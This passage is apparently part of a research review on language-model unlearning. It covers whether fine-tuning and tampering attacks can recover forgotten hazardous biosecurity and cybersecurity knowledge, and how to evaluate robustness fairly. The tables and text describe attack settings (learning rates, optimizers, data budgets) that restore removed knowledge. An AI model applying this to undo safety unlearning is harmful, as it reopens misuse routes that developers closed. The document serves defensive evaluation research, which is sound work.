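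These runs support the weak claim better than the strong one. Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it needs testing on new runs. Damage also usually builds up over a run, so the threshold separates early updates from late ones. In *RepSelect*, longer runs forgot more before the attack but were less robust after it, and the researchers suggest that later updates are less robust. The 50 runs therefore can't show whether forgetting is fragile because of the damage or because it came from later updates.

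Comparisons between methods are also inconclusive. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, RMU preserved 99.2% of the model's utility but remained highly vulnerable to recovery. This is compatible with the strong claim, which doesn't require every gentle edit to be robust. But it does imply that some method could do well on all three of the benchmark's scores, and none did. The strong claim therefore depends on newer methods built to be selective, including CIR and RepSelect, whose developers report robust forgetting with little loss of capability.

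### A dispute over a damaged baseline

Researchers disagree about how much damage ordinary unlearning has to do. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the June post, compares two training runs. In the ordinary run, the loss on the retain set rose sharply along with the loss on the forget set. The other run used Disruption Masking, which allows a weight to change only when the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign. This run raised the forget loss without raising the retain loss.

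Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author on the held-out attack, objected in the comments under Sondej, Yang and Windys' post that the ordinary run had left the model effectively useless. Roger guessed that the retain loss would barely rise with the right settings, and wanted a comparison with a more believable baseline.

One of the authors agreed that a lower learning rate for forgetting would let the retain training keep up better, though not perfectly, but said that the run would take much longer. The plot was separate from the paper's other experiments and was meant to compare damage in two fast runs with the same retain learning rate. The author accepted that it might mislead readers into thinking that ordinary unlearning always does this much harm, and suggested that it might be better to say that Disruption Masking needs less computation to reach the same forgetting within the same damage limit.

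The reply weakens the plot as evidence for the selectivity argument. Some of the damage came from running the ordinary method too fast, and a slower run could have avoided it. The plot also doesn't include a relearning attack, so it can't show which edit would resist relearning. Roger had asked for relearning curves too, in case the paper's attacks were too short, and the author promised to use the held-out attack in the next paper.

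### Weak attackers and inseparable knowledge

An attacker with little data may be unable to rebuild a badly damaged model. In the toy example, if the developer cuts g to 0.1 as well as s to 0, an attacker who trains only on the forgotten fact starts with a gradient on s of −0.1 instead of −1, so relearning begins ten times more slowly. An attacker who first trains on ordinary text can restore g and remove this delay, but in a real model that might take a great deal of text and computation.

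Sondej and colleagues have reason to take this objection seriously, since they argue that repairing a model needs a lot of computation and still misses some of the damage. In their view, long training has brought the weights close to their best values, so developers should avoid damaging them in the first place. Yet their explanation of relearning requires attackers to repair shared concepts with little computation. Both can be true, because an attacker needs only enough repair to recover certain answers, whereas a developer wants every ability back. At some level of damage, though, even a rough repair should need more computation than a small attacker has. Xu and colleagues' most aggressive unlearning runs, which relearning failed to reverse, may be examples. The weak claim is therefore safest for models that still work reasonably well.

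Some knowledge may also have no separable part, as in the third row of the table. When Wybitul and colleagues removed biology from their models, performance fell more in neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry than in distant ones. The unlearning methods had no retain data for those neighbours, so better data might have protected them. But better data couldn't separate a harmful use from a legitimate one if both depend on the same fact. In such cases forgetting does reduce capability, as the trade-off view holds. The toy example suggests that this loss may give little protection, because anyone who retrains the lost legitimate ability also restores the harmful one.

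Tendencies such as cruelty or flattery may be especially hard to separate. Sondej and Yang treat representations that are common across texts as irrelevant to the fact they want to remove, but they warn that this assumption fails for tendencies, which often rely on common representations. Fine-tuning still reversed an early attempt, described in the same comment thread, to remove a tendency to make threats, though perhaps more slowly than it reversed the baseline. RepSelect later removed tendencies better than standard methods did, but on answers about animal abuse, the average probability of each token after an attack was only about 13% below the original model's.

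## Telling a robust model from a ruined one

A relearning attack recovers little from a model that has lost the targeted knowledge, but it also recovers little from one that never forgot it or one that can no longer answer anything. Stronger unlearning makes that last outcome more likely, so researchers who measure only recovery can mistake a ruined model for evidence that losing more capability makes unlearning more robust.

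### Collapsed models and models that never forgot

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of removing cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on retain data. As a control, they added random noise to Qwen's feed-forward layers, moving the weights about as far as pruning did.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity before attack (%) | After attack (%) | MMLU before attack (%) | After attack (%) |
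|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 44.6 | 43.0 | 58.6 | 57.7 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.3 | 25.4 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 27.0 | 42.4 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Zephyr, pruning | 34.4 | 37.6 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, original | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen, random noise | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen, pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |

The attack raised cybersecurity accuracy by 15.4 points after RMU and by only 1.1 points after gradient ascent. But the gradient-ascent model was at chance on both tests. Gradient difference and NPO also left Zephyr at chance on both.

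The noisy model, by contrast, passes the test because it had kept nearly all its cybersecurity knowledge, so the attack had little to restore. Its accuracy fell by 2.7 points during the attack, compared with 1.2 points for the pruned model, so a ranking based on recovery alone would place noise above pruning as an unlearning method.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found both kinds of false robustness among eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much unlearning had changed the loss's sensitivity to each weight on the forget set, on related material worth keeping, and on Wikipedia text. This sensitivity had hardly changed in three models, and the attack raised their forget-set accuracy by at most 0.6 points. It had changed a great deal in three others, even on Wikipedia text, and their accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points. The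 remaining five gained between 5.9 and 30.2 points.

Across the eleven models, recovery tended to be larger where sensitivity on the forget set had changed more. This is partly because the models that hardly changed had little to recover, so the pattern does not by itself show that bigger edits are less robust.

Collapse can also be temporary. When Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, utility fell to 0 and extraction strength to 0.033. One pass over the retain set brought utility back to 0.596, about the level of the retrained reference, and raised extraction strength to 0.392. An attacker with only the forget set raised extraction strength to 0.104. That attacker had far less data and so took fewer steps, but the selectivity argument would also lead us to expect this result if gradient ascent had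 mainly broken shared abilities that retain data can repair. The attack on the Zephyr model that stayed at chance may have been too weak.

Researchers usually exclude collapsed models from their comparisons, and the cutoff they choose can change the result. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared software framework for testing unlearning, excludes models that lost more than 20% of their utility and models that did not forget enough. Chen and colleagues' exclusions are harder to follow. On Qwen, gradient difference lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 24.5%, and the attack raised it only to 27.5%. They label this model degenerate and leave it out of their ranking, although its MMLU accuracy before the attack was 72.6%, higher than the pruned model's 66.8%. They may have a good reason, since a model that writes garbled text can still score well on multiple-choice questions. But a 20% limit on the fall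 in MMLU would have kept the model in the ranking, where it would have beaten the pruned model on both MMLU and robustness to the attack.

### How the choice of score changes the answer

Even when every model still works, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same attack. Suppose a developer applies one unlearning method at a weak and a strong setting, and tests the resulting models with four-choice questions. The original model scores 60% with or without the attack. The retrained reference scores 25% before the attack and 30% after it.

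| Measure | Weak setting | Strong setting | Setting that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after unlearning | 40% | 26% | |
| Accuracy after attack | 50% | 44% | Strong |
| Rise during attack | 10 points | 18 points | Weak |
| Accuracy after attack, as a share of the original's | 83% | 73% | Strong |
| Share of lost accuracy regained | 50% | 53% | Weak |
| Gap to the retrained reference after attack | 20 points | 14 points | Strong |
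| Reference's rise divided by the model's rise | 0.50 | 0.28 | Weak |

The stronger unlearning setting removed 14 more points of accuracy than the weaker one, and the attack recovered eight of them, leaving the attacker with six points less. Someone who believes in the trade-off can cite the six-point difference, while a sceptic can cite the eight points recovered. Accuracy after the attack matters most to a developer worried about misuse, because it measures what the attacker ends up with. The rise in accuracy during the attack measures how much of the apparent forgetting was superficial, but it favours models that forgot little to begin with.

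Published studies use several of these measures. Ataee and Triantafillou report the rise. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the share of the original's accuracy. Even when all the knowledge is gone, guessing alone would give a rate of 25/60, or 42%, in the example. *OpenUnlearning* divides the reference's rise by the unlearned model's rise and caps the result at 1, so a model scores 1 if it relearns no faster than one that never knew the facts. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) treats the reference's whole relearning curve as the target.

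Final accuracy and the rise in accuracy also rank models differently in real data. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the attack raised one model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 20.2% to 37.2% and another's from 31.7% to 43.3%. The first model ended with lower accuracy but had the larger rise, 17.0 points against 11.6. Almost five of those 17 points only brought it back up to the level of guessing. The researchers consider rises from different starting points hard to compare, so they also attacked models unlearned with two methods, having stopped the unlearning at nearly the same forget-set accuracy.

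How much knowledge a model appears to recover also depends on how its answers are scored. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attacked models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they took the most probable letter (A to D) as the model's answer, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially for models unlearned with NPO.

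### Attacks that test nothing

An attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The table gives extraction strength for one-billion-weight models that had unlearned 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors and were then trained for one pass over its forget and retain sets together. *OpenUnlearning* rated extraction strength the most reliable of twelve measures of forgetting.

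| Attack | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| AdamW, rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| Adagrad, rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
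| Plain gradient descent, rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks like the most robust method, with a score below the retrained reference's. Doubling the rate makes it the least robust by a wide margin. At the highest AdamW rate, the three methods look almost equal because the attack damages the models, and the reference's utility falls from 0.593 to 0.446. Plain gradient descent barely changes the models at a rate that is destructive with AdamW, presumably because AdamW rescales small gradients into much larger steps.

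Chen and colleagues exclude settings where no model's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10. Pruning has the lowest score of the three methods in all eight remaining settings. But its utility before the attack was 0.405, compared with 0.581 for RMU and 0.568 for NPO, so these runs do not compare methods at equal capability loss.

The rule would also discard an effective attack if all the models tested were robust. Including a model already known to be fragile solves this problem. Here that model is RMU, whose rise from 0.035 to 0.461 shows that the attack can recover hidden knowledge.

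The length of the attack matters as well. With AdamW at a rate of 10⁻⁵, extraction strength rose as follows:

| Passes over the data | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The pruned model is only 0.05 above the reference after one pass, but 0.39 above it after ten. The reference itself reaches 0.365 after ten passes, because training on the forget set teaches the facts to a model that never had them. The pruned model gets most of the way to that score in five passes. It therefore relearned much more slowly than the RMU model, but still much faster than a model that had never seen the authors.

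### Held-out facts as a guard against reteaching

The held-out attack doesn't need a retrained reference model, which would take too much compute to produce for knowledge from a large model's original training. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates with six passes each and took the best accuracy on the held-out facts, averaged over two random splits. They estimated the sampling error at no more than about 5.5 percentage points. They unlearned from plain sentences but attacked with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format.

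A researcher can check that the facts are independent by running the same attack on a model that never learned any of them. Deeb and Roger did this with Random Birthdays, a set of invented names and birth years, and accuracy never exceeded 31.2%, not far above guessing. An earlier version of the dataset had a few duplicate names with different birth years, and the attack recovered the birthdays after all three unlearning methods. With the duplicates removed, it recovered them after only one.

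TOFU's multiple-choice questions fail the same check. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy improved markedly on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. They blame spurious correlations in the data, and the model may, for instance, have learned what a correct option tends to look like. Extraction strength seems less vulnerable, since the retrained reference scored 0.059 after a pass over the retain set in Chen and colleagues' tests.

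Splitting the facts by topic is a stricter precaution. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the attacker trained the unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. A topic split could make the attack too weak, because the attacker's topics may share little with the held-out ones. But attacks can succeed across topics. Deeb and Roger also split MMLU by subject area, and their attack still recovered most of the lost accuracy.

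Deeb and Roger tested whether their attack misses knowledge that a model hides fact by fact. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the model. They used other birthdays as the retain set, which forced the model to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving everyone else's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. They are unsure how well this artificial case represents hiding that arises naturally.

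### Facts taught by fine-tuning

Random Birthdays and TOFU both test facts that the experimenter adds by fine-tuning, which may be unusually easy to remove permanently. When Deeb and Roger unlearned facts from the model's original training, the attack restored accuracy to at least 88% of the original model's. On Random Birthdays, it restored accuracy to less than 35% of the original model's after unlearning with gradient difference or training on random wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would give about 25%, so these two methods can have left little of the knowledge intact. Recovery was still high for RMU.

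Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that take both images and text. It compared real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and in both pairs the knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed much faster under unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou found that most methods hardly changed the models' sensitivity on TOFU, which fits the idea that removing a fine-tuned fact takes only a small edit.

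Results on TOFU may therefore understate how much capability a model must lose for hazardous knowledge to stay forgotten. A selective method that does well on TOFU still has to succeed on facts from a model's original training.

### What a fair test needs

Two unlearning methods should be compared at the same capability cost before the attack. Otherwise, the more damaged model may look robust only because it learns everything more slowly. Chen and colleagues also compare pruning with RMU at matched utility, and pruning keeps its advantage. Tests of one method at several strengths, such as Deeb and Roger's runs of RMU, can't hold capability cost constant, so they should report it at every strength and include some measure of written answers.

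The researcher should tune the attack separately for each model, as a real attacker would, and show that it recovers knowledge from at least one of them. If the attack uses forget data, the researcher should also run it on a reference model retrained without that data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) gives the unlearned model and the reference the same data and training budget. If no reference exists, the researcher can use held-out facts instead, provided that a model that never learned them fails the same test.

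Finally, researchers who claim robustness should state how much data, how many steps and which learning rates they allowed the attack. Feng and colleagues propose that researchers also disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information the attack may put into the model. They also found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the attacker's data had the same format as the unlearning data.

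A successful attack can be stronger evidence that knowledge survived unlearning when it uses little training data. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with RMU. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in the model.

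## What happens when one method is applied more strongly

Researchers have tested the trade-off view by changing one setting of a method, such as the learning rate, and attacking each resulting model. If the view is right, attackers should recover less of the forgotten knowledge as unlearning gets stronger, even while the model is still useful. In most of these tests, they recovered about as much from strongly unlearned models as from gently unlearned ones, until unlearning had ruined the model. The clearest exception is a method that became much more robust with longer training, with no measured loss of capability.

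### Stronger RMU under a held-out attack

Deeb and Roger published the first such test in October 2024. They used RMU to remove the dates of twentieth-century events from Llama 3 8B, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. They lowered the retain coefficient α from 1,000 to 0, which strengthens unlearning, and ran their held-out attack on the resulting models.

As α fell, forget accuracy dropped first, while retain accuracy stayed largely intact. Lowering α further eventually reduced retain accuracy to 25%, about what guessing gives on four-choice questions. Even then, forget accuracy after the attack remained high, so most of the dates were still in the weights.

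At α = 0 there is no retain loss, so the retain loss can't have prevented RMU from forgetting properly in that setting. Deeb and Roger conclude that the need to preserve other abilities is not what stops these methods from removing information.

They also ran RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers with looser limits on damage. These runs allowed retain accuracy to fall by up to 10%, 30% or 100%, compared with 5% in their main comparison. The attack still often restored forget accuracy under the 100% limit, which allows any amount of damage. But "often" leaves room for exceptions, and they say the methods removed little information "especially" when retain accuracy stayed high, so extra damage may have helped a little in some cases. A run allowed to lose 30% may also have lost less.

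RMU may be a poor method for testing very strong unlearning because, unlike gradient ascent, it has a built-in stopping point. Its forget loss reaches zero once the activations match their random target, so lowering α relaxes a constraint but doesn't push the activations past that target.

### Gradient ascent beyond collapse

Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent much more strongly. They sorted the outcomes into four regimes by how far accuracy dropped during unlearning and how much of that drop remained after relearning.

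| | Relearning restores forget accuracy | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy barely falls | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| Retain accuracy collapses along with forget accuracy | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Developers want the irreversible, non-catastrophic regime. Xu and colleagues don't set numerical boundaries between the categories, and they acknowledge that precise boundaries would be hard to set because they depend on the method and the task.

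Their main experiment used Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights. The model received 100 unlearning requests one after another, each for a new batch of scientific abstracts and code. The attacker then briefly fine-tuned it on all the forgotten batches together. They controlled the strength of the unlearning through its learning rate. The table gives accuracy in percent, presumably at predicting the next token.

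| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after attack | Retain accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | | |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The slight rise above the original accuracy suggests that the attack retaught some of the forget set, but reteaching can't explain the rest of the recovery. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, unlearning reduced the model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 39.6% to 0%. Fine-tuning on abstracts and code brought it back to 39.9%. Such a small amount of unrelated text can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the ability must have survived in the weights.

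At the highest rate, relearning restored neither the unlearned knowledge nor the model's other capabilities. Retain accuracy stayed at 1.8% and the mathematics score at 0, so the model is useless to both the attacker and the developer.

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, retain accuracy had already fallen to 6.2%, yet the attack still succeeded completely. Gradient ascent therefore begins to resist this attack only at rates that leave the model too damaged to be worth keeping. It is less clear how suddenly the resistance begins, because the next rate tested is six times higher.

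Three other open models, with three to eight billion weights, behaved the same way. Unlearning at 6 × 10⁻⁶ cut their forget accuracy to below 2%, but the attack fully restored it. With unlearning at 5 × 10⁻⁵, forget accuracy stayed below 4% after the attack.

The point at which relearning stops working also depends on the task and the number of unlearning requests. When Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to remove mathematical problem solving from Qwen2.5-7B, six requests reduced its GSM8K score from 80.1% to 0, and relearning restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, relearning restored nothing.

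### Partial resistance at a very high cost

Methods gentler than gradient ascent gave less extreme results. After 100 requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵, NPO left Yi-6B with a forget accuracy of 37.8% and a retain accuracy of 37.9%. The attack raised them to 57.0% and 45.6%, which were 72% and 70% of their original values. Forget accuracy was still 22 points below its original level, but this apparent robustness came with a similar proportional loss in retain accuracy, so NPO had not removed the forget set in particular.

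Xu and colleagues found more selective resistance when they tested four other methods, RMU, UnDIAL, AltPO and PDU, with the same series of requests. UnDIAL lowers the probability of the tokens to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions. AltPO rewards the model for giving alternative answers to the questions it should forget. PDU flattens the model's predictions on the forget set while keeping the retain loss within a limit.

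| Method | Retain accuracy before attack at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | At 5 × 10⁻⁶ | At 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forget accuracy after attack at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | At 5 × 10⁻⁶ | At 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.6 | 38.5 | 5.1 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| UnDIAL | 59.4 | 49.2 | 18.4 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 61.3 |
| AltPO | 56.2 | 43.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 52.4 |
| PDU | 53.1 | 35.8 | 4.8 | 74.8 | 72.1 | 41.2 |

Raising the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ made unlearning only slightly more robust to relearning. With RMU, retain accuracy fell by 20 points and the attacker's final score fell by 1.3 points. PDU had the best tradeoff in absolute terms, with a 17-point drop in retain accuracy and a 2.7-point drop in the attacker's final score.

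The highest rate provides the best evidence for a trade-off in any of these tests. After the attack, the four models had retain accuracies between 54.9% and 60.2%, not far below the original 65.5%, but their forget accuracies were 18 to 38 points below the original. So stronger unlearning made some of the targeted forgetting last, even when the attacker had the entire forget set.

These models' retain accuracies, 5% to 18%, were too low for release. A developer might first repair a model by training it on retain data, since even the attacker's training restored most of its general ability, but this could also bring back the forgotten material. When Xu and colleagues trained a collapsed gradient-ascent model on retain data, forget accuracy rose from 0% to 75.9%.

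The attack may also have been badly tuned at the highest learning rate. After six requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵, gradient difference had barely changed Yi-6B, whose forget accuracy was 77.0%. Fine-tuning on the forget set should have raised that accuracy, but it lowered it to 61.6% and cut the GSM8K score from 37.8% to 7.3%, so the attack itself damaged the model. Xu and colleagues list each relearning run under the same learning rate as the unlearning before it. If they used that rate for both, the attack's learning rate rose with the strength of the unlearning, and an attack at a lower rate might have recovered more from the most damaged models.

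### A selective method and weaker attackers

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never saw a model irreversibly lose the targeted knowledge while keeping its other abilities. They came closest when they added WAGLE to gradient difference and let the attacker train only on retain data or unrelated text. WAGLE estimates how much each weight influences the unlearning and restricts the update to the most influential ones.

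In one run, 50 unlearning requests at 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered Yi-6B's retain accuracy by 9.6 points, to 55.9%, and its forget accuracy to 37.8%. Fine-tuning on a retain set half as large as the forget data raised forget accuracy only to 46.9%. In another run, at 4 × 10⁻⁵, capability fell by 14.1 points and forget accuracy fell to 27.8%. Fine-tuning on as much unrelated text as there was forget data raised forget accuracy only to 31.5%. Because the attacks differed, we can't tell from these runs whether the stronger setting was more robust.

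The next table helps show how demanding these attacks were by giving forget accuracy after attacks on a Yi-6B model known to relearn easily. Before the attacks, gradient ascent over 100 requests at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ had reduced the model's forget accuracy to 0.

| Amount of attack data, relative to the forget set | Forget data | Retain data | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
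| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The attacker recovers almost nothing with a tenth as much retain data as forget data, which makes the forgetting look permanent, but recovers most of what was lost with the same amount of forget data. A half-sized retain attack on this model would probably have reached between 11% and 45%, so the first WAGLE result is weak evidence of robustness.

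The second is stronger. A full-sized attack with unrelated text brought the gradient-ascent model back to 65.7% but the WAGLE model only to 31.5%, although their learning rates and numbers of requests differed. WAGLE seems to have made recovery harder for attackers without forget data, while reducing capability much less than gradient ascent did. But an attacker with even a tenth of the forget set might still succeed.

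### Longer training at no measured cost

In JensUn, the method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, more unlearning produced a large gain in robustness. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set, and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

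JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it measures how much two probability distributions differ, but it is more commonly used and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

The two measures also push the model differently at the start. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The total size of the gradient on the model's raw output scores is

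2(1 − q) for KL, and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for JSD

If q is 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. At that stage, the retain loss has no gradient because the model hasn't yet moved away from the original. The KL version therefore changes the model sharply before the retain loss can restrain it, and the quality of the model's answers drops and doesn't recover. With the Jensen–Shannon version, the forget and retain gradients stay nearly balanced, so a developer can train for longer without ruining the model.

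The experimenters trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 100 facts about five little-known historical subjects, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as remembered if the model correctly answered any of many rewordings of the question. By this measure, the original model remembered 76% of the facts. They ran four unlearning methods for 200 and 400 steps, then fine-tuned each model for 600 steps on the retain set or on unrelated general knowledge. Win rate measures how often a judging model rates the unlearned model's answers above the original's, so 0.5 means equal quality.

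| Method | Steps | Win rate | Forget accuracy before attack (%) | After training on general knowledge (%) | After training on the retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 0.22 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 0.15 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL version | 200 | 0.36 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL version | 400 | 0.38 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 200 | 0.37 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 0.36 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
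| JensUn | 200 | 0.48 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 0.53 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Doubling the number of unlearning steps barely changed how much the attacker recovered under the first three methods, even though answer quality fell further with gradient difference. With JensUn, doubling the steps cut forget accuracy after the retain-set attack from 23% to 3%. The two JensUn models looked almost identical before the attack, so ordinary tests of forgetting would not have shown the improvement.

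After 200 steps, JensUn had lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.6% to 57.7% and accuracy on related historical questions from 60.1% to 56.0%. The comparison of 200 and 400 steps measures capability only by win rate, which rose from 0.48 to 0.53. With 300 test prompts, that rise may be chance. The drop of 20 points in recovered facts is too large to be explained by sampling error, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell how much it would vary with the random seed.

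Attackers with some of the forgotten facts also had little success. Besides the attack that trained on two of the five subjects, the experimenters made a model forget 20 facts about the Salem witch trials and then retrained it on some of them for 1,000 steps. Training on two facts recovered none of the held-out ones, and training on five or ten recovered one. Rounding the weights of the 400-step model to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing. These tests don't compare the two lengths of training, so only the retain-set attack provides evidence that longer training increased robustness.

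It is unclear why the extra steps helped. The shape of the loss explains why JensUn can train for longer without damaging the model, but not why forgetting that already looked complete became harder to undo. Using "No idea" as the target isn't enough by itself either, since the KL version also trains towards a fixed refusal and remained easy to reverse. Perhaps the first 200 steps taught the model to refuse, and later steps changed the representations it would otherwise use to recall the answers.

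### Equal damage, different robustness

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* covers eight methods for removing biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with eight evenly spaced checkpoints saved from each method's training run. It reports attacks on all 64 models and on a publicly released TAR model. The main comparison uses the checkpoint from each method that best balances forgetting and general ability. The table shows four of the eight methods. MT-Bench grades written answers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Representation rerouting trains the model's activations on hazardous text to point away from their original direction.

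| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | WMDP biosecurity before attack (%) | After the strongest tampering attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 0.78 | 70 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 52 | 0.13 | 25 | 67 |
| TAR | 54 | 0.12 | 28 | 36 |
| RMU | 59 | 0.68 | 26 | 57 |
| Representation rerouting | 61 | 0.76 | 26 | 66 |

Gradient difference and TAR did almost the same damage, and both models had trouble writing fluently. Yet attackers restored nearly all the knowledge after gradient difference and little of it after TAR. The other four methods kept MMLU between 59% and 63%, and their WMDP scores after the attacks were between 64% and 71%. Gradient difference therefore did much more damage than those four methods without making the model more robust to relearning. TAR's resistance probably came from the simulated attacks in its training, and attacks in later tests overcame much of it.

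This comparison uses one checkpoint per method, so it can't show whether checkpoints of the same method that lost more capability resisted the attack better. The researchers released the 64 models, so others could check this by plotting accuracy after the attack against capability loss for each method.

### Why extra strength may leave recovery unchanged

The selectivity argument would explain the flat results, because fine-tuning repairs damage to shared concepts. When Sondej and Yang stopped ordinary methods before general performance had worsened by 0.1%, accuracy on the forget set had fallen by at most one percentage point. Applying such methods more strongly therefore adds mainly forgetting that fine-tuning can reverse. Their own selective method, CIR, caused much more forgetting within the same limit, but allowing ten times as much disruption added little.

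Attacking every model for the same number of steps could also produce a flat line followed by a sudden drop. Suppose relearning takes 20, 40 and 80 steps at three settings of a method, and the attacker trains for 500. All three models look equally fragile, although the strongest setting made relearning take four times as long as the weakest. If the next setting requires 5,000 steps, its unlearning looks irreversible. Deeb and Roger's attack made up to six passes over 628 facts, which may be long enough to hide such differences. By contrast, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points under six of the eight methods, so a longer attack could have hidden very little delay for those six.

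An experimenter would need the whole relearning curve at each unlearning strength to distinguish slower relearning from lasting removal. Slower relearning helps somewhat against attackers with few resources, but an attacker who can download the weights can usually run a few hundred more training steps.

The kind of unlearning step matters as well as the number. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) mixes ordinary gradient steps with zeroth-order steps, which estimate the direction of improvement by trying small random changes to the weights and comparing the losses. Twenty steps of each kind gave the best balance between forgetting and robustness to relearning. With 20 gradient steps but only 10 zeroth-order steps, the model was less robust. The researchers think the zeroth-order steps guide the model towards weights from which relearning is harder, while the gradient steps mainly make the forgetting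 more precise. If so, adding gradient steps can lower the forget score without making the forgetting last.

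## How far the weights move and which weights move

Applying an unlearning method more strongly usually moves the weights farther from their starting values and also changes weights that a gentler update would have left alone. If distance makes unlearning more robust, developers should expect to lose some capability, because large changes tend to damage a model. If it matters more which weights change, a smaller change to the right weights could make the unlearning last longer and do less damage.

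### Distance in image classifiers

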